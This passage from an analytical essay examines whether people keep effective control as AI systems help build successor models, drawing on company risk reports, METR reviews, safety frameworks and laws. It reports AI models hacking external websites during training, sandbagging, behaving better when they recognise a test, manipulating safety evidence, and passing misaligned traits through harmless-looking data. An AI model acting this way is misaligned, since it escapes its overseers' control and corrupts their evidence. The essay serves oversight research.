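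Google DeepMind made a similar claim in 2025, reporting that AlphaEvolve had sped up the training of the Gemini models it runs on. Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger told TIME that recursive self-improvement "in the broadest sense" is already happening. That sense requires only that AI assist with development, so the claim would be true however much of the code people read before merging it.

### Formal and effective approval

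Formal approval is a person's sign-off on a change. Approval is effective only if that person understood the change and could have refused it. The engineer who signs the duplicate-removal patch gives formal approval. That approval would be effective if the engineer had worked out what the new program counts as a duplicate, seen what it removed, and had the authority to reject the patch.

If an engineer spent an hour reading every 100 lines of new code in 2024, and total reading time stays the same, then eight times as much code leaves 7.5 minutes for every 100 lines, or 4.5 seconds a line. If output grew to 45 times the 2024 level, every 100 lines would get 80 seconds, or less than a second a line. At that speed a person can see roughly what a patch is about, but can't follow how it handles an unusual case.

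The real decline may be smaller, because engineers who no longer write code have more time to read it, and an AI summary can direct them to the part that matters. However, a summary by the agent that wrote the patch will probably leave out whatever the agent overlooked, so an engineer who relies on it may approve code that does something other than what the summary describes.

Companies also have a strong incentive to shorten reviews. Anthropic refers to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about what happens when only part of a process gets faster:

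speedup = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Here *p* is the share of the original time spent on the part that gets faster, and *s* is how many times faster it gets. If writing code took 80% of the time and reviewing it 20%, writing eight times faster makes the whole process only 1 / (0.2 + 0.1) ≈ 3.3 times faster. Even if writing took no time, the process would be only five times faster. A larger speedup requires more reviewers, less reading or automated review, and adding reviewers costs much more than either of the other two.

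Effective approval also requires the ability to refuse. Most reviewers have it formally, but in practice a refusal holds up colleagues, agents and sometimes very expensive machines. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic has made about $895 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing. Spread evenly over two decades, that is roughly $5 million an hour. One reviewer would never idle all of that equipment, but a reviewer who wants another day to think about a training run will know that the delay is costly.

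Reviewers also get tired. A Boston Consulting Group study of 1,488 full-time US workers, cited by Transformer, found that managing several AI agents can cause acute mental fatigue, or "AI brain fry". An Anthropic employee wrote of days when everything works and others when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". This is one person's impression, but someone in that position can still approve a change they hardly understand.

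Anthropic's published figures on output don't measure any of this. More useful figures would be how long reviewers spend on a change, how often they reject one, and how well they do on the planted-flaw test that Pistillo and colleagues suggest. A high rejection rate alone would prove little, since a reviewer could reject many clumsy patches and still miss a dangerous one.

### What automated checks and sampling can restore

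Automated checks apply the same standard to every change, however many there are in a day. They can also enforce simple limits, such as blocking an agent from editing the tests used to evaluate its work. They are probably better than hurried people at catching faults that someone can describe in advance. They give much less protection against faults that nobody anticipated, or against changes that correctly follow mistaken instructions.

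Companies can save the reviewers' time for a sample. Suppose Anthropic's staff thoroughly read a random 1% of 30,000 daily changes. That makes 300 changes, which six or seven people could manage in a day at ten minutes each. If a fault appears in *n* changes and reviewers read a fraction *f* of all changes, the chance that they see it at least once is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If reviewers read a random 1% of changes, they have a more than 99% chance (1 − 0.99^500) of seeing at least one of 500 changes affected by an agent's bad habit. A one-off change, such as a duplicate-removal patch, has only a 1% chance of being read. A company can therefore use sampling to measure the general quality of its agents' work, but not to replace approval of a rare change with large effects.

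A better plan is to read a small random sample of all changes, plus every change in the most sensitive places, such as the code for rewards, training data and monitoring. Someone then has to decide what counts as sensitive. Our patch might not qualify, because the agent would describe it as making an existing program faster. The rule would have to depend on which files a change touches, regardless of how its author describes it.

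The timing of the review also matters. Engineers can reverse a faulty merge within minutes if no training run has used it yet. After one has, they may have to retrain the model or accept the damage. Reviewing a sample of changes a week after they are merged can therefore be soon enough for a website but too late for a model.

Some problems may not be visible in any single change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* separately addresses "diffuse sandbagging", in which a model would quietly do poor work across many tasks. Each piece could look like an honest mistake or a mediocre idea. The company judges that catastrophic harm from this is likely to be mitigated if the misalignment behind it is of a kind the company already knows about or appears only in certain contexts. Automated monitoring can look for patterns across thousands of changes better than an engineer who sees one patch at a time.

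### Traits that pass through harmless-looking data

Research on training data suggests that people may not be able to understand every change, however much time they have. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a language model to love owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They kept only the answers that consisted of numbers in the right format, then trained a second copy of the original model, without the instruction, on these lists. This "student" named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before the training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

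The same thing happened with misalignment, a more worrying trait. The researchers used a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code to generate lists of numbers, then removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A student model trained on the remaining numbers gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students trained on numbers from ordinary models. Traits also passed through computer code and written-out reasoning. AI classifiers and human inspection didn't detect the traits in the data.

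The explanation depends on the two models starting from the same weights. Suppose further training has moved the teacher's weights by a small amount *Δ*. For a given piece of text, let *J* describe how a network's outputs respond to small changes in its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *JΔ*. A training step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's (reducing the squared difference between them) moves the student's weights by *ηJᵀJΔ*, where *η* is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. To see whether this goes in the teacher's direction, multiply the two movements together:

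*Δ* · *ηJᵀJΔ* = *η*|*JΔ*|² ≥ 0

The result can't be negative, so imitating the teacher on any text, even text unrelated to owls, either moves the student towards the teacher or leaves it no further away in that direction. The proof covers only small steps, so experiments were needed to show that the effect survives ordinary training.

Traits generally didn't pass between models with different starting weights, so a company that pretrains a new network from scratch has less to fear from the previous model's data. In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025) traced the effect to a few places in the text where teachers with different preferences would have written something different. Small changes, such as rewording the prompts, usually suppressed it. In practice, an accidental trait would often be lost this way, but a company couldn't count on that.

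Developers now use older models to produce and grade large amounts of training material, and models of the same generation often share a starting point. A reviewer with plenty of time and full authority to refuse could read every list of numbers in the training data, find nothing wrong and sign. The approval still wouldn't be effective, because what matters is how the data changes the weights. The reviewer would also need to know which model produced the data and what was wrong with that model, and somebody would have to test the model trained on it.

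### What Anthropic told investors about human control

Anthropic had to describe such problems to investors in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its planned sale of shares, which it filed on October 26 and amended twice in November. The prospectus warns that as Claude speeds up the company's work, Anthropic may lose sight of some processes, which could become "difficult for any individual or group of humans to understand and control" (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). Human approval could then stop being effective even if people kept signing off on changes.

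The amendment of November 2 went further. Hunt's *Anthropic Flags RSI Threshold Nearing in S-1A* (2026) reports that Anthropic doesn't expect to be able to let Claude design and build successive frontier models safely without meaningful human supervision or understanding, even if this becomes technically possible. The company was also considering changes to its safety policy to keep people in control of developing these models. A Chinese translation in IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026) instead says that the company doesn't *plan* to give Claude this freedom. Hunt's version is the more cautious reading, and it leaves Anthropic room to change its mind, because an expectation about safety can change when a new model does well on its tests, while a plan at least commits the company to something.

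Neither account specifies which decisions a person would have to approve. A rule might cover new architectures, the start of large training runs, changes to rewards, or only the final choice of a successor. These options would have very different effects on the daily work of a company that merges 30,000 changes.

Documents written for investors call for some caution. Sceptics and IT之家 note that a prospectus is partly promotion and that a claim to be close to self-improving AI could attract buyers. Companies also list risks to protect themselves from later lawsuits, so they may mention dangers that never materialise. The statement about supervision is more informative than most such warnings because it concerns something the company could choose to do.

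Eight days later, in the second amendment, Anthropic said that it had met a threshold in its policy for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". The threshold is met, roughly, when models improve in one year as much as they normally would in two, and AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the difference. The company based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't meet the threshold by itself, though it was uncertain. METR's staff mostly thought that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks, with 1.3 or 3 times also plausible.

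The policy's plans for this stage emphasise monitoring the work more than requiring sign-off. Anthropic aims for what it calls an "eyes on everything" state, in which it records critical development activity and uses AI to look for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems. The records could show afterwards who changed the duplicate-removal program and when. They could also help people notice a bad change in time to stop it, if the AI recognises the problem and someone acts on the warning.

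Anthropic (2023) introduced the *Responsible Scaling Policy* as a voluntary framework and has revised it many times. On December 2, 2026, its web page still listed version 3.4, from July, as the latest. If a new version requires human approval of certain decisions, the value of that requirement will depend on what the approvers can see. Requiring a signature on every change to the training data would have put a person's name on our patch, but that person would have needed a list of the examples it deleted to notice that the refusals were gone.

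## Who decides on internal use and release

A company makes at least two decisions about a model's use, one on internal deployment and one on public release. Public release gets more attention because it comes with a launch date and a system card, a long document describing the model and its test results. But internal deployment has more influence on the next model, because a fault in an unreleased model that writes training code or grades answers can carry over to its successor. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026), which sets out the company's safety rules, warns that models used heavily inside AI companies could "manipulate how their successor systems are trained and deployed" and could also manipulate the evidence about their safety.

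Internal deployment usually happens gradually. A researcher tries an unfinished version, a team adopts it, and eventually most of the company's agents run on it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, treats internal deployment as a separate stage between research, when OpenAI keeps models in sandboxes (closed-off computing environments), and external deployment.

Models can do damage even during research, because reinforcement learning often lets them run code and use tools. In an incident that came to light in July 2026, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet. By late September, OpenAI was arguing in *Towards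 safety cases for frontier AI training* that no frontier reinforcement learning run should continue without structured safety documentation. Permission to continue training can in effect be permission for a model to act, so a company may have to make three decisions, on continued training, internal use and release.

### Models that stay inside

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report describes two unreleased models. The commentator Zvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 1 is broadly similar to the company's Mythos models, while Model 2 is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and will stay internal. Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. Its lead on an index of general ability was only about a month of progress. Model 2 may be better at AI research than at other things,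 but Mythos 5 scored below its predecessor on the research test, so a difference of a few points may mean little.

Anthropic told the news site Axios that Model 2 is one of many exploratory versions it trains without intending to release them. But Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company uses Model 2 "heavily" for coding and agentic work. The word "exploratory" may explain why Anthropic trained the model, but it doesn't describe how much the company relies on it. Zvi suggests other reasons for not releasing it, for example that it is specialised or dangerous, or that Anthropic doesn't want to speed up competitors.

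In April, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to a small group of cybersecurity partners because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, according to the summary of the system card in jc-aiwiki's *Claude Mythos Preview*. Meanwhile, Anthropic was using the model more autonomously than any of its predecessors. These decisions aren't necessarily inconsistent, because Anthropic ruled out a general release to prevent misuse by strangers, and a company knows its own staff. But keeping a model inside the company doesn't address the danger that it might misbehave on its own, which is probably greatest where it has access to training code and other models.

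Outsiders have disputed whether OpenAI applied its own rules to an internal model. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI said that the model behind the July incident appeared to meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which requires safeguards before development continues. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, agreed. On August 7, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out this level for an unreleased model, Astra. On September 1, it confirmed the designation, its first at that level, in *Path to Astra*. OpenAI therefore made the designation only after it had trained and run the model, which is hard to avoid when the evidence comes from running it.

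### The people who decide

At Anthropic, specialists draft a Risk Report every three to six months, and colleagues criticise it. The report covers what the models can do, how they behave, what protections are in place and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's scaling policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and how it affects development and deployment. They share the result with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects board members.

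The board and the Trust normally hear about the decision afterwards. They have to approve the report only if "marginal risk" plays a major part in the decision to go ahead, an exception that GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* also describes. For example, if Anthropic concluded that the industry's models were dangerous but that its own added little danger because competitors would carry on anyway, the executives couldn't proceed on that argument without that approval. Otherwise, the policy gives neither body a veto over a particular model, though the board can presumably still overrule or replace the chief executive.

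The rules for internal models depend heavily on the company's judgement. A Risk Report must cover an internal model only if Anthropic has determined that it could pose risks from misalignment or automated research well beyond those of models in an earlier report. At a minimum, this includes any model that Anthropic deploys for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". If Anthropic makes such a determination between reports, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of the determination, even if the model was already in use. For example, if a model started work on March 1 and Anthropic recognised the added risk on April 15, the analysis would be due on May 15. By then, the model could have been helping to build its successor for more than ten weeks. The next full report would review whether the decision to deploy the model was reasonable.

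Staff provide another check. They can't stop a deployment, but they can make it harder to hide a bad one. At least 200 employees see the full Risk Report, and anyone at the company can anonymously report a suspected breach of the policy, including to an executive who doesn't answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group reviews one report on what a model can do and another on how well the safeguards work, then advises the company's leadership on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse the decision. The framework is clearer than Anthropic's policy about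 who can overrule the executives, although the board would need to know about a decision in time to reverse it.

In August OpenAI also gave its staff a rule for stopping models while they are working. If automated monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. Unless those teams can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. That month OpenAI's leaders also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models for two weeks and put the largest planned run on hold, which shows that people there could still stop a run when they chose to.

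In the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, the bodies that may approve a response when a model approaches a danger threshold include the company's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council and a Google compliance council. Samadi's *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* lists the steps, from early-warning tests through an assessment of the remaining risk to a "safety case", a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. In September 2025 the company extended safety cases to large-scale internal deployment of models that pass its thresholds for AI research. That was a clearer commitment on internal use than either competitor had made at the time, but the framework is less clear about which person makes the final decision.

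### When AI supplies the evidence

Only people make the decisions under these procedures, but they rely on test results that AI now helps to produce. Anthropic reported in the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that its staff had used the model to debug the software that tested it, analyse the results and fix problems under time pressure. The company acknowledged that a misaligned model could use such work to distort measurements of its abilities, though it didn't consider this a significant risk with Opus 4.6.

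AI systems also do much of the questioning and grading. In an automated behavioural audit, one Claude model tests another model in many invented situations, and a further Claude model scores the transcripts. Anthropic reported that in such an audit Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour and was somewhat more likely to accept claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify, so Claude graders don't simply approve other Claude models. Shared blind spots are a harder problem, as they are when Claude reviews its own code. Two graders with independent errors that each miss 10% of bad answers will both miss only 1%. But if half of each grader's misses come from a shared blind spot, both will miss more than 5%, and adding a third grader with the same blind spot hardly helps.

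Anthropic included a review by Claude in the August Risk Report. Zvi notes that Claude raised a concern in it that when developers know what the alignment tests will measure, their training may improve the results without improving the model. This criticism was useful, but people were free to ignore it. The policy recommends that once AI systems do much of the research behind risk assessments, companies treat key evidence as possibly manipulated.

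Models that recognise a test can behave better during it than they otherwise would. OpenAI therefore combines fixed tests with adversarial audits and monitoring of real work, including work inside the company (*How we measure alignment*, 2026). Real work provides better evidence of how a model will behave, but a company can collect that evidence only by using the model. Internal deployment thus becomes part of the testing for public release, and the people who approve internal deployment have to decide before that evidence exists.

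Monitoring can also miss incidents when they happen. In one set of evaluations, Claude had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Zvi points out that Anthropic discovered this only when it reviewed its records after the trouble at OpenAI.

Some release decisions rely on comparison with an earlier model. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the company reasons that the model shows no new worrying traits and is no more capable overall than Fable 5, which it had already judged to pose very low alignment risk. This saves a lot of work when models arrive every few weeks, but a mistake in assessing Fable 5 would carry over to the assessment of Opus 5 and of any later model compared with either.

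### What outside reviewers add

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report argued that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk from automated research because it couldn't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, this argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff members, because the model already did too well on most of the autonomy tests for them to be informative.

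METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also objected to the survey's wording and small sample. Even if 16 randomly chosen employees had all said no, up to 17% of all staff could plausibly have said yes. The argument also did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before being able to fully automate it. METR agreed that the risk was very low but thought the report did not give enough evidence to show it.

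METR agreed because of other evidence that appeared after Opus 4.6's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any field of research. Nobody outside Anthropic can collect that kind of evidence about Model 2. The review also came after Opus 4.6 was released, so it could improve the company's reasoning but not affect the decision to release the model.

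Anthropic has to commission a full outside review only if a Risk Report covers a model that crosses the company's threshold for automated AI research and the report's public version leaves out important information. The reviewers see a nearly complete version of the report and have 30 days to comment publicly. They cannot have a financial interest in the company. The Trust approves the choice of reviewers and, since April, can request a review in other cases, though it hadn't done so for the August report.

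*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an essay on the company's thresholds, points out that the GPT-5.5 system card lists outside evaluators for biological risk, cybersecurity and sandbagging but none for AI self-improvement. The essay proposes that independent bodies should decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. This would give them much more power than METR has as a reviewer, since a company can publish a critical review and still release the model.

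### What the companies' thresholds measure

All three companies' rules call for stronger protections when AI research ability reaches a set threshold. Either of two conditions meets Anthropic's threshold. The first is that its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second is "dramatic acceleration", meaning that AI progress reaches twice the fastest rate sustained without much help from AI, and that automation plausibly accounts for much of the difference.

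In Anthropic's example of such a doubling, a normal year brings three times as much compute and algorithms that are three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Two normal years bring 9 × 9 = 81, so one year at the doubled pace has to bring an 81-fold gain. Doubling researchers' productivity might produce much less than this, because research also needs compute and time for experiments.

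Anthropic clarified the threshold's definition in April, then reworded it in July to settle a difficult case. Suppose progress would have fallen to half its usual rate because the easy ideas had run out, and AI made up the whole difference. AI would then account for half of all progress, but under the new wording the threshold would not be met, because the overall rate would be unchanged. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should mark the start of runaway improvement, and such a trend might continue at the same rate. That is defensible, but it allows a company to come to depend on AI for half its progress without crossing the threshold. Zvi expects AI companies to adjust a threshold whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and argues that rewriting rules under pressure defeats the purpose of setting them in advance.

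The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels for self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if its effect, relative to 2024, is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches "Critical" if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if, for several months, progress is fast enough to complete a generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. A company whose rate of progress had tripled would pass Anthropic's speed threshold, if AI was plausibly the reason, but fall well short of OpenAI's "Critical" speed threshold.

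Google DeepMind has one level for AI that has substantially accelerated progress and another for AI that can do the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at a comparable cost.

| Threshold | Speed of progress | Ability of the model | Authority of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, automated AI research | Twice the earlier rate, plausibly because of AI | Could replace all research staff (alternative test) | Not measured |
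| OpenAI, High | Not measured | Equivalent to a mid-career engineer for every researcher | Not measured |
| OpenAI, Critical | Five times the 2024 rate | Superhuman research scientist (alternative test) | Not measured |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Substantially above historical rates | Not measured | Not measured |
| Google DeepMind, automation | Not measured | Could replace any team that improves AI | Not measured |

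The gap in the last column matters because authority can change while the other two stay the same. A company whose staff choose every experiment could double its rate of progress with better tools. Another company could let a mediocre agent choose all its experiments without crossing any of these thresholds. Anthropic's rule about models doing fully autonomous research comes closest to filling the gap because it depends on how the company uses a model.

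OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with the law, defines loss of control as people's inability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This definition concerns people's authority over a model, but the document's three tiers again measure the model's ability. A model at the second tier, for example, can work like an expert on long tasks and reliably evade monitoring. The tiers could help a company notice that it is about to lose authority over a model, but not that its staff have already handed over that authority voluntarily.

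AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, notes that reaching the High threshold for self-improvement triggers security controls, which mainly protect a model from theft. It finds no rule at this level about what the model may do inside OpenAI. At the Critical threshold, OpenAI would have to halt development until it had worked out what safeguards would be adequate.

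### What the law says about internal use

The laws use cruder thresholds. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties apply only to those that also have over $500 million in annual revenue. Aesop Academy's *OpenAI Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) explains that these large developers must publish a yearly framework showing how they manage catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk of a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

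Under SB 53, a large developer's framework must describe how the developer reviews risks and protections when it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". The framework must also address the risk that a model used internally might circumvent oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The state learns something about models like Model 2 this way, but it can't refuse permission to use them. The law covers human authority only indirectly, by including serious crimes committed by a model without meaningful human oversight in its definition of catastrophic risk.

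OpenAI has followed this wording closely. It says the processes in its *Frontier Governance Framework* apply to models deployed externally and "in some cases internally", where a model might circumvent oversight. This scope leaves out a well-behaved model that steers research in a poor direction because nobody reads its proposals.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Legislators amended it to resemble California's law, with similar duties on internal use, but companies will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. An earlier version would have banned companies from deploying models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law has no such ban, so the company decides whether to deploy a model, as in California.

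The EU's AI Act gives regulators more power over release. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of such models must assess and reduce risks, including risks from development, and the European Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. But most of these duties depend on placing a model on the European market. According to one of the Act's explanatory recitals, a company doesn't do this by using its own model for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service and don't affect people's rights. A model that only does research might fit that description, but it's less clear whether one that helps to build a commercial product would.

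The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, requires more detail. Signatories assess risks throughout a model's life and send regulators a report when they put it on the market. The report must describe how the company has used the model, including in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* adds that OpenAI has committed to reconsider these reports at least every six months for its most capable models. The required description of a model's use is the most direct legal disclosure of AI's part in building AI, but companies provide it when they release a model, and Model 2 might never be released.

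No federal law in the United States gives officials a say over internal use, and even a voluntary scheme for reviewing models before release has been hard to establish. CIO Dive reported in May that President Trump had been due to sign an order creating one but dropped it that day, saying he didn't want to endanger the country's lead over China.

### Proposals for shared limits

Companies now say they would find it easier to hold back if competitors had to as well. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI wants developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and to pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. This bears more directly on human authority than a test of speed does, but OpenAI does not specify where the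 limit would lie or how a developer would pass the check.

The UK Prime Minister's Office reported on November 30, 2026, in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, that Andy Burnham wants countries to agree that humans must always remain in control of AI. He warned that AI could reach a tipping point where it improves itself without human direction. Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham wants international principles to come before a British law.

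The compact is the only one of these rules and proposals that makes human control the main requirement. But it is a principle, and doesn't yet specify which decisions people must keep. A company could claim that humans were in control whether its board had studied a new model for a month or its agents had started using the model because nobody objected within an hour. To distinguish these cases, the compact would have to require effective approval for both internal deployment and release.

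## Whether human control of these decisions limits the risk

Public sources suggest that people at AI companies still choose the problems, authorise the largest training runs and decide on releases. It is tempting to conclude that AI-assisted engineering is only as dangerous as the people in charge make it. Written out, the argument is:

1. People set the goals, approve the changes, and decide on internal use and release.
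2. Whoever holds these decisions can steer the process or stop it.
3. A process that people can steer and stop has the risks of a powerful tool, not those of a system that directs itself.
4. Therefore, AI-assisted engineering has the risks of a powerful tool.

The argument works well against the claim that AI development is already out of human control. A company that finds a fault in its agents' work can still switch them off, retrain the model or cancel its release. But the people with authority over these decisions may lack the time or information to make them well, or may be unwilling to say no.

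### Whether people hold the decisions

The evidence that people are in control is strongest for the largest decisions, such as which problems to work on and when to start a major training run. The evidence that they approve individual changes is weaker, because Anthropic merges 30,000 changes in a day and people can't read most of them carefully.

AI also still needs people for some of the work. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training. Researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life" suggesting that it might soon do so. However, a company can need people's labour without leaving the decisions to them. For example, an engineer might spend a week repairing an agent's code without questioning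 the agent's plan.

### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

People can't steer a process well if it moves faster than they can understand it. The best outside evidence on speed is METR's assessment of Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but had free access to Anthropic's models, which it used mostly to analyse data. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR did not try the unreleased models itself and had not asked to.

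The main public measure of how fast Anthropic's models are improving is AECI, the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. PyTorchKR's *METR의 Anthropic 내부 AI R&D 가속 평가* (2026), a summary on a Korean developer forum, reports that the models gained 15 points a year before October 2025 and 29 points a year since. METR puts the new rate at about 1.9 times the old one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

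The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other parts of the analysis, such as its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Including models from all developers reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

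The result also depends on models that the public can't use. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the released models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos and otherwise steady progress. The newer internal models make a lasting change more plausible. But Anthropic may have had an unusually slow period before late 2025, which would make later progress look fast by comparison.

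METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause, but thinks that factors other than AI contributed substantially in late 2025. One employee said hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share.

The 80% figure is AI's share of the acceleration in Anthropic's progress, not its share of all progress. If the old rate of progress was 1 and the new rate is 1.9, the acceleration is 0.9, and AI's share of that is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. On this simple reading, AI accounts for about 38% of Anthropic's current rate of progress (0.72 / 1.9). The calculation doesn't depend on who makes the decisions.

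Readers have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and making models more capable. METR disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. It also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in the future if it criticised redactions.

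The assessment is good evidence that progress has sped up, though not of exactly how much. It shows far less about who decides which experiments to run. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. This sounds like AI-assisted engineering, with researchers choosing among ideas and agents implementing them. But AECI could rise by the same amount if agents chose most of the experiments. METR doesn't claim that AI is improving itself without human involvement.

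Faster progress can weaken human control even if Anthropic gives its agents no more authority. Six months may pass between the company's Risk Reports. When progress on AECI was 15 points a year, that meant a gain of 7.5 points between reports, but at 29 points a year it would mean 14.5. Reviewers who kept to a six-month schedule would have to judge almost twice as much change each time.

### Whether Anthropic had already crossed its threshold

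Anthropic defines "dramatic acceleration" as a doubling of the rate of progress that is plausibly due to AI, and this threshold is supposed to give an early warning. In August 2026, the public version of the company's Risk Report described the speed-up from AI as significant but still less than a doubling. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic also acknowledged growing uncertainty about the risks from autonomous systems.

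The private version of the Risk Report was less definite about the factor of 2. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just under 2, and Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

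In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR also finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. These judgements are compatible because the threshold should give warning before the danger arrives.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5%, far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates, so nobody could have determined by measurement which side of the threshold Anthropic was on. The company had to choose how to describe a result this close, and its public statement was firmer than the private evidence supported.

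In the first week of November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 6, Ajeya Cotra argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic appeared to have met it already. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and hadn't seen the unredacted version. On November 10, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold.

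Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, said in response to METR's assessment that he had reached many of the same conclusions, and that AI was speeding up the company's research, though it was hard to determine by how much. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. The second reason is a serious one, because publishing a way to speed up AI research could increase the danger METR was trying to measure.

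The delay still mattered. At 29 points a year, AECI rises by more than nine points in the 118 days from July 15 to November 10, as much as it used to rise in seven and a half months. People inside Anthropic made all the decisions about what to measure and disclose. Anyone outside who relied on the threshold for a warning may have received it only after a fairly large further rise in AECI.

### Cotra's estimate of a tenfold speed-up

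Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the rate of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. A model's capability depends on both training compute and better algorithms and architectures, which Anthropic sometimes calls "compute multipliers". If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, the multipliers must improve more than twice as fast to double overall progress.

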